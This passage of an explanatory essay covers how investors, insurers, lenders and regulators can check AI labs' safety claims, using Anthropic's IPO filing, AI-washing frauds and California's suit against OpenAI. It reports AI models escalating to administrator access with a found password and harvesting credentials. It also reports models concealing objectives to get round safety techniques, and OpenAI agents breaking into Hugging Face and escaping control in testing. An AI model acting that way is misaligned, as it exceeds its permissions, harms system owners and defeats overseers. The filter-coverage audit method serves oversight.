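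| Protection | Large investor in a private lab | Small buyer of listed shares |
|---|---|---|
| Technical test | Can make the deal depend on it | Can try the public product |
| Customer calls | Can ask for the whole customer list | Can read what customers publish |
| Warranties | Can negotiate the wording | Has the prospectus, and the law on false statements in it |
| Repeat check at closing | Can refuse to pay | Relies on the underwriters, the banks that sell the shares |
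| Later information | Can negotiate inspection and notice | Gets quarterly reports and public announcements |

The underwriters are the closest thing a small investor has to a due diligence team. They question the company before the share sale and again just before it closes, but the company pays their fees, and they earn nothing if the sale falls through.

### Start-ups that exaggerated their AI

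AI-washing means making false or exaggerated statements to investors or customers about a company's use of AI. In the best-known recent cases, an investor could have easily tested the claims.

Nate promised that users of its app could buy goods from any online shop with one tap. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed the purchases. Federal prosecutors charged him with fraud in April 2025, and the SEC sued him. They alleged that the app's true automation rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors, mostly in the Philippines, completed the orders by hand. Prosecutors said Saniger restricted access to the internal dashboard that showed the rate. By the time he was charged, Nate had run out of money and sold its assets, and its investors had lost nearly all the money they put in.

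An investor could have bought a few dozen items under names Nate wouldn't recognize, then asked for the logs of those orders. The investor could also have checked Nate's financial accounts, since contractor costs should barely change when orders double if software does the work.

Presto Automation, a Nasdaq-listed company, sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. In January 2025, the SEC found that Presto had not told investors that all its installed units ran on another company's technology for about a year. Presto later claimed that its own version removed the need for human order-takers, but off-site workers still had to help with most orders. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC imposed no fine, partly because of the company's poor finances.

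Presto had also advertised that its system handled more than 95% of orders without human intervention, and later changed the claim to say without intervention by restaurant staff. The second version could be true even if someone in another country typed in every order. An investor needed to ask what share of orders reached the kitchen without anyone, anywhere, listening or typing.

Builder.ai, a London company that promised to make building apps easy, raised about $450 million from backers including Microsoft and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. It collapsed in May 2025 after cutting its 2024 revenue figure from $220 million to about $55 million. Federal prosecutors in Manhattan asked for its accounts and customer lists. Former engineers said that the company's AI tools were real and that human developers built customers' apps alongside them, contradicting a popular story that 700 Indian engineers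 had been impersonating the AI. The more important problem was revenue, which an investor could have checked by calling customers and matching invoices to bank receipts.

Juries convicted two more founders in August 2026. Brent Kovar took about $24 million from at least 400 people for Profit Connect, which he promoted as an investment business run by AI software (Faridi, 2026, *Las Vegas Entrepreneur Found Guilty In Multimillion Dollar Crypto Investment Fraud*). Prosecutors called it a Ponzi scheme, in which earlier investors receive later investors' money. Japheth Dillman told investors in his company Block Bits that its automatic trading platform was running when it wasn't (Law360, *Founder Of Crypto Startup Block Bits Convicted Of Fraud*). Those investors lost nearly $1 million (Faridi, 2026, *Gaming Company Founder Convicted Of Allegedly Defrauding Investors*). A statement obtained directly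 from an exchange would have shown whether the platform had made any trades.

These companies mostly exaggerated what their software could do. That kind of exaggeration is a smaller worry at a frontier lab, because customers use the models every day and would notice if they didn't work. But customers rarely see a safeguard at work, and the product can be more pleasant to use without one.

### Anthropic's registration statement

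On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its registration statement, the document, including the prospectus, that an American company files with the SEC before selling shares to the public. Investors can sue over false statements in it, so Anthropic's lawyers and directors have more reason to check every sentence than they would for a blog post.

Nearly a third of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing are about risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, told CBS that such lists are often sprawling. Much of this one is still unusual. Anthropic tells investors about the cybersecurity tests in which its models got into real systems, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. In one incident, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator,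 collected more credentials, changed settings and read someone's personal information.

Anthropic adds that it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to escape oversight. Elsewhere in the filing, it warns that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). An investor should read the two passages together, because finding no evidence is less reassuring if the models are getting better at hiding it.

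Investors would also benefit from comparing the filing with Anthropic's other documents. Anthropic writes that its most capable models "could provide meaningful assistance to malicious actors" seeking dangerous weapons, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), which is consistent with its August risk report. But customers read on the November launch page that Fable's safeguards are strong, while investors read that the company's safeguards are incomplete and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". Both statements can be true, but an investor can't learn from either how much traffic the filters cover or how often they fail.

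Anthropic doesn't promise shareholders that its safety policies will stay the same. It calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a "voluntary framework", and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the goals in the accompanying roadmap are "no hard commitments". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went from version 3.0 in February to version 3.4 by 8 July. An investor who wants a particular protection to last needs to have it written into a contract.

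### What the amendments changed

A company can amend its registration statement several times before the sale. Some people accused Anthropic of hiding its third-quarter results because the October version left them out. Mowshowitz thought that was unfair. He believed Anthropic wasn't equipped to prepare full results to the required standard in 26 days, and he expected the next amendment to include them.

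The third-quarter results arrived about a week later, in an amended filing. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became a loss of $567 million in the third, on revenue of $17.0 billion. The amendment also put Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing power at $895.4 billion and added new text about AI safety. Mills had reported commitments of $750 billion from the first version, though the two figures may not count the same contracts. An investor who read only the October filing would have missed these changes.

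ABC News reported on 10 November that the next filing set a price range of $70 to $78 a share (*Anthropic seeks $70 to $78 a share in new IPO filing*, 2026). Anthropic fixed the price at $83 on 18 November, the day the SEC declared the registration effective (Anthropic, 2026). That valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). By the closing two days later, Anthropic and a few existing shareholders had sold 1.127 billion shares (Anthropic, 2026), worth about $94 billion at that price.

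The filings of a lab's suppliers, customers and shareholders are among the few independent sources that a small investor can check for free. SpaceX, xAI's parent company, listed in June. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that SpaceX's filing revealed a contract under which Anthropic would pay xAI $1.25 billion a month for computing power, while Anthropic's own filing was still confidential.

### Who could make Anthropic miss a revenue target?

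Mills calls the filing "unusually candid", while Mowshowitz thinks it plays down the danger. They are looking at different things. Anthropic lists many dangers, but Mowshowitz wanted to know how much money the company would give up to avoid them, and he thinks it understates its willingness to do so.

*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) suggests three tests of that willingness: whether someone has authority to pause a release, whether the company could afford the delay, and what happens to managers who bypass the rules.

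Sharma explains that Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement on a risk report and the plans based on it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve any report that relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI would create much of the risk anyway. An outside shareholder can do little to enforce the trust agreement, because a lawsuit requires a group that has held at least 10% of certain voting shares for a year and keeps them throughout the case. In a $1.5 trillion company, a 10% stake is worth about $150 billion, although votes don't match value exactly.

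To test whether a company can afford to wait, Sharma would ask the finance chief to model a 90-day launch delay. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the offering, according to Mowshowitz. Its operating costs in the third quarter were about $17.6 billion, so that money would have covered seven quarters at that rate, even with no revenue. Anthropic could evidently afford a 90-day delay. It is less certain that its managers would choose one, so an investor should ask whether their bonuses depend on launch dates.

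The filing contains much less about what could happen to people who own no shares. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, points out that it presents catastrophe and job losses as possible costs to Anthropic. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", covering harm to everyone else. A prospectus is meant to inform investors, so the gap reflects the type of document more than a fault in how Anthropic used it. But an investor still can't treat a long list of risks as an assessment of the harm a model might do.

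Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that Anthropic also warns that its candour "may be used against us in litigation" and that its positions on AI safety could bring "political backlash". Both risks give investors financial reasons to want the company to say less.

### Checking one claim from start to finish

Suppose a lab tells an investor, "Our filters block dangerous biology requests on all traffic." The lab is claiming both that every request goes through a filter and that the filter works. It hasn't defined "dangerous", and "all traffic" is probably false, because labs often exempt vetted biologists and their own testers.

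The investor should first get the lab to restate the claim so that it could be shown to be false:

- *Coverage:* on 1 March, every request to the models named in the contract passed through the biology filter before the user got an answer, except on the routes listed in a schedule.
- *Effectiveness:* on the same date, the filter stopped at least 95% of a set of test requests that an independent specialist had written and the lab had not seen.

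Next, someone has to list every route to the models. Besides the public app and the service for businesses, these may include cloud companies that resell the models, coding tools, staff accounts, contractors' platforms and outside evaluators. The list should start from the servers, not from the lab's own list of products. The investor's engineers then compare the number of requests that reached the servers with the number that reached the filter. One day at an imaginary lab might look like this:

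| Route | Requests at the servers | Requests at the filter | Listed exemption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public app | 600 million | 600 million | No |
| Business customers | 395 million | 395 million | No |
| Vetted biologists | 4.6 million | 0 | Yes |
| Contractors who rate answers | 0.4 million | 0 | No |

The imaginary lab could truthfully report that 99.5% of its traffic is filtered, but the contractor traffic in the last row makes its coverage claim false. That volume is realistic, since Anthropic's 133 million unfiltered exchanges over eleven months come to about 400,000 a day. A random sample of 1,000 of the imaginary lab's requests would contain no contractor requests about 67% of the time, so the engineers have to compare the totals for each route.

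Investors should also compare the settings with the logs. The settings may show a filter as on even though a later change has bypassed it. If most routes produce 20 alerts per million requests and one route produces none in a million, the filter or the logging is most likely off on that route.

An outsider then sends test requests along each route from ordinary accounts. These requests don't need to ask for a real weapon recipe. The lab and the tester could agree on a harmless phrase that the filter must always block, just as antivirus makers agreed to treat the EICAR test file, a harmless piece of text, as a virus. Any answer to that phrase would expose a gap. Because a dishonest lab could program its filter to catch only that phrase, the tester should also send unannounced requests that are harmless but that the filter's rules should still catch. Specialists have to measure the filter's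 effectiveness separately, under tight security.

The investor can ask for the coverage statement as a warranty, without the words "to the company's knowledge". With those words, the warranty would have been true at Anthropic throughout the eleven months, because nobody there knew about the gap. A lab may object to paying for an innocent mistake, but it can check coverage on its own computers before it signs. The objection is fair for a warranty of effectiveness, because no lab can promise that nobody will ever find a way round its filter.

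Compensating investors is an awkward remedy for a failed biology filter, because they would not be the main victims. The contract could instead require the lab to close any gap in the filter's coverage within a day, search the unfiltered conversations for misuse, and pay an outsider to review that search.

On closing day, the engineers repeat the count and the outsider repeats a few test requests. If they find a new route without a filter, the investor can withhold the money until the lab fixes it.

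After closing, the lab should have to notify investors within a few days of adding an exemption or discovering a gap. Sharma recommends that companies buying AI services get similar notice, a right to have the problem fixed, and a way out of the contract. If the lab is publicly listed, telling only one investor may be a legal problem. American rules generally bar listed companies from giving important private information to selected shareholders unless those shareholders agree to keep it confidential, and agreeing may leave them unable to trade. A public notice that leaves out how to exploit the gap would avoid this problem and reach small investors too.

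### Would investors use this power?

Most buyers have little leverage, as Anthropic's offering shows. It priced above its range after demand was much stronger than expected, according to reports cited in Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). Anthropic also increased the number of shares on offer to 980 million, from the 825 million that Michael Parekh (2026) gave in his newsletter a week earlier. A fund that insisted on testing the filters would probably have lost its place to one that didn't.

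Some investors are harder to replace. Amazon and Google together stood to own more than a quarter of Anthropic (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO set to price at the top of its range*), and Parekh reports that companies in the AI chip supply chain planned to invest $26 billion alongside the offering. But a company that sells computing power or chips to a lab earns more when the lab grows quickly, so it may not want to slow a release. Underwriters are better placed to check a lab's safety claims, because a single check would serve every buyer and no buyer would have to risk its share allocation by asking for one.

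Investors may also prefer not to ask about a lab's safeguards. Suppose that skipping a safeguard would earn a lab worth $1.5 trillion an extra $2 billion, but would add a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, so their expected loss is $1.5 billion, less than the $2 billion gain. The expected loss to everyone together is $10 billion. A pension fund invested across the whole economy would bear more of the damage than a fund that owns only AI shares, so it has more reason to care. But investors' checks can't replace rules that protect people who hold no shares.

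Research firms treat some of these questions as relevant to price. Before the filing, PitchBook (2026) gave Anthropic's governance a score of 8.0 and expected the filing to move it to between 5.5 and 8.5, depending partly on how much control the founders had. The filing confirmed that the founders would keep a lot of control, and buyers paid more than the company had first asked. Buyers may still have considered governance, since they might have paid even more without the founders' special share.

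Even a good check can become a formality. A lab that knows the questions can prepare a standard answer, and an investor's junior staff can tick the boxes without reading it. Investors can reduce this risk by changing the test requests each time and asking the lab to report failures. A report that lists three gaps and when the lab closed them is better evidence that someone looked for problems than a report that lists only passes.

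### What insurers and lenders could demand

An insurer can ask for the same evidence, and a lab that answers falsely can lose its cover. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy it had sold to International Control Services, an American electronics manufacturer. The manufacturer had stated that it required a second proof of identity from people logging in to important systems. After a ransomware attack, Travelers alleged that this protected only the firewall and not the server the attackers had broken into. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. An insurer could likewise seek to cancel a lab's policy if the lab said its filters covered all traffic and they did not.

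Insurers could require labs to have an outsider count their filtered and unfiltered traffic each year as a condition of cover. They could also charge higher premiums for each unexplained route and require labs to report gaps promptly. If several insurers used the same test, they would build up comparable records on labs, which they now lack.

Insurance is much less suitable for catastrophes. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns in its filing that the whole insurance industry may not have enough capacity to cover one. The United States partly solves this problem for nuclear power by requiring each large reactor to carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, all the operators pay into a shared pool of about $16 billion. Labs could form a similar pool, which would give each a financial reason to care about the others' safeguards, but a pool of that size would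 cover only a tiny fraction of the $10 trillion disaster in the example above.

Lenders receive the same interest however successful the lab becomes, so they gain little from a risky release and can lose their money if it goes badly. They can also act quickly. When Builder.ai's revenue figures proved unreliable, its lender Viola Credit seized $37 million from its accounts, which left the company unable to keep operating. A loan agreement with a lab could require regular outside tests of the lab's safeguards and prompt reports of any gap.

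A harsh penalty could backfire, though. Mills notes that some of Anthropic's agreements are linked, so a default on one could trigger defaults on others. If a single unfiltered route could trigger those defaults, managers would have a strong reason not to look for one. A lender would learn more by giving the lab a few weeks to fix any gap it reports and reserving the harsh penalty for gaps it hides.

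A lab with more than $100 billion in the bank can also do without an ordinary loan or insurance policy. Lenders have the most influence when they finance computing equipment, because even the richest labs need so much of it. Augment describes a reported lease of about $36 billion of chips, whose arrangers were dividing it among several lenders. Those lenders could have asked for a test of the filters before the chips were switched on.

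## What must labs prove by law, and what follows from a false statement?

A lab with plenty of money can refuse a test that an investor, insurer or lender asks for, but it must allow one that the law requires. Lawmakers can require a lab to publish its safety claims, to be truthful in them, and to let someone else check them. Most current law requires publication and truthfulness, but very little of it requires outside checks.

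### California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. Its main duties fall on companies that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year, and explain any important change within 30 days.

When the company releases a model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular confidential summaries of the risk from models it uses internally.

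None of this requires an outside check. A company must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in its assessments, but it can lawfully report that they took no part. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained shortly before the bill passed that lawmakers had dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million of revenue about every eight minutes, although the limit applies to each violation.

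SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a company manages it. Large developers also may not mislead about whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

Suppose a lab writes, "Catastrophic risk from our models is low." If its executives sincerely believed this but had ignored bad test results, their good faith alone would not protect the lab. The ban covers some careless errors as well as lies. But there is no agreed way to measure catastrophic risk, so a lab could defend quite different ratings as reasonable.

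It is easier to test whether a lab followed its framework, if the framework is clear. Nolan reported on a watchdog's accusation that OpenAI broke SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a dispute largely about how to read one ambiguous passage. SB 53 sets no minimum standard for what a framework must promise, so a lab that promises little, or promises it vaguely, faces less legal risk.

The rule on incident reports also has a large gap. Unless an incident involves death, injury or an actual catastrophe, it counts as a "critical safety incident" only if a model deceives its developer to get round controls. The deception must also materially raise catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it. In July, in the most widely discussed AI incident of the year, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI may not have had to report it under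 this definition.

New York's RAISE Act will be similar to SB 53. Lawmakers first passed a version that would have barred labs from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that removed this ban and brought the text close to that law. The act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee the labs.

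| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
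| Outside evaluation | Not required | Not required | Expected, with exceptions |

### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses this risk. These companies must test their models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. For models released before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

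A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to meet these duties. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies.

The code comes closest to a general requirement for outside checks. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test a model. They can skip the outside test if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already met the code's standards, or if they searched early and found no suitable evaluator. Few organisations can do this work, so the second exception could apply often. The lab chooses the evaluator. The full report goes to the European Commission's AI Office, but the public may see only a summary.

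The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a company that gives it misleading information, whether deliberately or negligently. For Anthropic, a fine of 3% of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion at its third-quarter rate. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing other parts of the Act, mainly the rules for high-risk uses of AI, but not the start of these enforcement powers.

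The Commission has had these powers for only four months, so it is too early to judge how it will use them. BaFin also had powers over Wirecard, and at first it used them against the company's critics.

### Can "low risk" be securities fraud?

American securities law covers almost anything a lab tells investors, including claims about safety. A false statement leads to liability only if it is material, meaning there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and its size.

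Suppose a catastrophe would make a $1.5 trillion lab worthless. A lab that presents a 1% chance of this as 0.1% conceals an expected loss of $13.5 billion. That is a lot of money but only 0.9% of the company's value, so a court could find the misstatement either material or immaterial.

Courts also dismiss claims over puffery, promotional language too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. In 2019 a federal appeals court threw out a suit over the health insurer Cigna's general statements about integrity and compliance. Courts would probably treat a promise to develop AI "responsibly" the same way.

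"Catastrophic risk is low" is more specific than that, but it is an opinion. Under the Supreme Court's *Omnicare* decision (2015), an honest opinion does not become unlawful merely because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead investors in three ways:

- The lab's leaders don't believe it. For example, they privately think the risk is high.
- It contains a false fact, as in "risk is low because our filters cover all traffic" when they don't.
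- The lab leaves out something about the basis for the opinion that investors would expect to be told, such as that nobody had tested the newest model.

The Court added that investors can't expect to hear every contrary fact. A lab therefore needn't publish each staff member's doubts, but it would take a risk by rating a danger as low after its own specialists had rejected the analysis.

What else investors must prove depends on where the statement appeared. Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general ban on securities fraud, applies to both private and listed companies. Investors who sue under it must show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about the truth, that they relied on the statement, and that it caused their loss. Suppose a lab tells investors that every request goes through its filters, and nobody there knows that its contractor platforms bypass them, as happened at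 Anthropic. A Rule 10b-5 claim would probably fail.

Section 11 of the Securities Act is much stricter. If the same sentence were in the lab's registration statement and were material, the lab would be liable to people who bought the registered shares, even though its mistake was honest. Its directors and underwriters could avoid liability by proving that they had investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the sentence. In *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), underwriters lost this defence because they had accepted managers' answers without checking them against the company's records. An underwriter who asks about a lab's filters should therefore check the answers against the traffic counts.

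Underwriters can usually rely on audited accounts, because the law treats the auditor as an expert who is separately liable for them. Nobody fills that role for a lab's safety claims. An evaluator could agree to be named as an expert in the prospectus, but it could be sued under Section 11, and few nonprofits could afford to lose such a suit.

The SEC can also act against mere negligence in the sale of securities. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle charges that it had misled investors about the 737 MAX, partly by assuring them after the first crash that the plane was as safe as any that had ever flown. Boeing neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings. The case shows that a broad safety assurance can count as a factual claim if the company knows of a specific danger.

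But all these rules compensate or protect investors. Under Section 11, buyers can recover no more than the fall from the offering price, so they can claim nothing if a failed safeguard hurts the public without lowering the share price.

### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of making misleading safety statements. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured customers and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments strong enough to contain them, but that it in fact broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

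Bonta sued under California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, and the complaint's caption does not cite SB 53. The older competition law is easier to use than SB 53 for a claim of deception. The state has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, but not that OpenAI intended to, and the law has no exemption for reasonable good faith. It also applies to statements made before 2026. The nuisance claim concerns the danger itself, regardless of what OpenAI said about it.

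California is seeking up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). That is far below SB 53's limit, but the total can be large if there are many violations. In a case over Johnson & Johnson's pelvic mesh implants, California courts counted each misleading leaflet and piece of marketing material as a separate violation, and the penalties came to $302 million.

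Most of the disputed statements are about procedures and safeguards, so OpenAI's records could settle many of them. Bonta had subpoenaed the company on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of every incident it knew about. He also alleges that it answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. If he wins access to the logs, the lawsuit will allow a check that no law previously required.

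OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). His claim that other labs share the problem has some support. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that METR and similar groups have told Congress that many labs rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them. But if a lab made a false statement about this weakness, the statement would still be false even if every other lab had the same weakness.

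Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally in June over harm to ChatGPT's users. The suit's ten counts include fraudulent misrepresentation, according to PPC Land (2026). Unlike California's competition claim, that count generally requires proof that the speaker knew a statement was false or didn't care whether it was true.

### A lawsuit built on the labs' own warnings

Four days before California sued, the nonprofits Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, also under the Unfair Competition Law. The nonprofits quote the companies' warnings about catastrophe and add, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." Their main complaint is that the companies are knowingly endangering the public and have no realistic plan to prevent a catastrophe, rather than that they falsely called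 their models safe.

The nonprofits want a judge to stop all five companies from developing or releasing new models. For a court to consider that, they must first show that they themselves lost money or property. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harms, an argument that California's Supreme Court accepted from a doctors' association in 2023. The companies had not responded when the Associated Press published its report (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

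One of the nonprofits' quotations is Anthropic's warning about the limits of insurance, taken from the registration statement the company had amended two days earlier. Anthropic's lawyers have a reason to disclose such risks because of Section 11, but this suit also gives them a reason to describe the risks as blandly as they can.

### Federal tests that the public can't see

In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which labs would give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October Lawfare published an analysis that called the result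 a licensing system in practice.

Here the government does check the models, but outsiders learn little from it. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to disclose information about the framework. Without knowing what the government tests or what counts as failure, an investor can't tell how demanding a test a federally approved release has passed.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new term for AI), which creates no legal duties. Each company agreed to set up internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence'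 Safety Accord*, 2026). He also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

The companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies also have until 31 January to put in place their own minimum standards for their technical controls, so an auditor could start work a month before there is a standard to audit against.

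A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission can treat a false public claim as a deceptive business practice, and investors can sue over one that affected the share price. A company would be taking a serious legal risk if it announced that it had an independent auditor when it didn't, but probably not if it hired a friendly auditor for a very narrow task.

### Should the law require audits?

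One proposal is the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues favour, which would supervise evaluators much as the PCAOB supervises audit firms.

Another approach is to license private verifiers. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose that a government set the safety outcomes it wants, license private organisations to achieve them, and require each AI company to buy oversight from one of these organisations. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. Californian lawmakers considered a related bill, SB 813, in 2025, but it stalled. It would have given a developer certified by an approved private body a defence in lawsuits over harm from its models.

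Licensed verifiers could adapt faster than a government agency and might attract better-paid specialists. But letting labs choose their verifiers would recreate the problem seen in Gujarat. Labs would have even more reason to pick a lenient verifier if its certificate protected them in court, so a licensing authority would need to order re-checks.

Companies can also capture public regulators. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. KPMG's American firm hired people from the PCAOB, obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, and improved the paperwork for some of those audits in advance. It settled the case for $50 million in 2019. Still, imperfect inspections seem better than none, because the research on inspections abroad suggests that they made auditors more willing to report bad news.

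Slow rulemaking is a more serious objection for AI. The PCAOB began consulting on new rules for confirming cash and other balances in 2009 and adopted them in 2023, three years after Wirecard collapsed. A lab might release several generations of models in one year. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by writing only lasting duties into law, such as independence, access to logs and unannounced re-checks. They could leave the choice of tests to a body that can revise them every few months.

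Compulsory audits could also entrench the largest labs. A $5 million audit would cost less than 0.01% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its current rate, but 5% for a company with $100 million in revenue. Congress accepted a similar argument in 2010, when it permanently exempted the smallest listed companies from having auditors check their internal controls. A revenue threshold like SB 53's would spare small developers, but would miss a small developer that trains a dangerous model. A threshold based on the model's capabilities would match the danger better, but applying it would require testing the model first.

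The hardest problem is that legal duties can give labs a reason to say less. SB 53 makes a detailed framework riskier to publish than a vague one. Bonta's complaint relies partly on OpenAI's admissions, and the nonprofits rely on Anthropic's warnings to its investors. Lawmakers can't ask courts to ignore what companies admit, but they can reduce the advantage of silence by requiring every large lab to answer the same specific questions, so that leaving out an answer would break the law. The questions could include what share of traffic bypasses each filter and which results would have stopped the last release.

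They could also lower the penalty for a lab that promptly reports its own mistake. An American pilot who accidentally breaks a rule, for example, can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator by reporting it within ten days to a system run by NASA. That protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, and a similar rule for labs shouldn't cover statements that managers knew were false.
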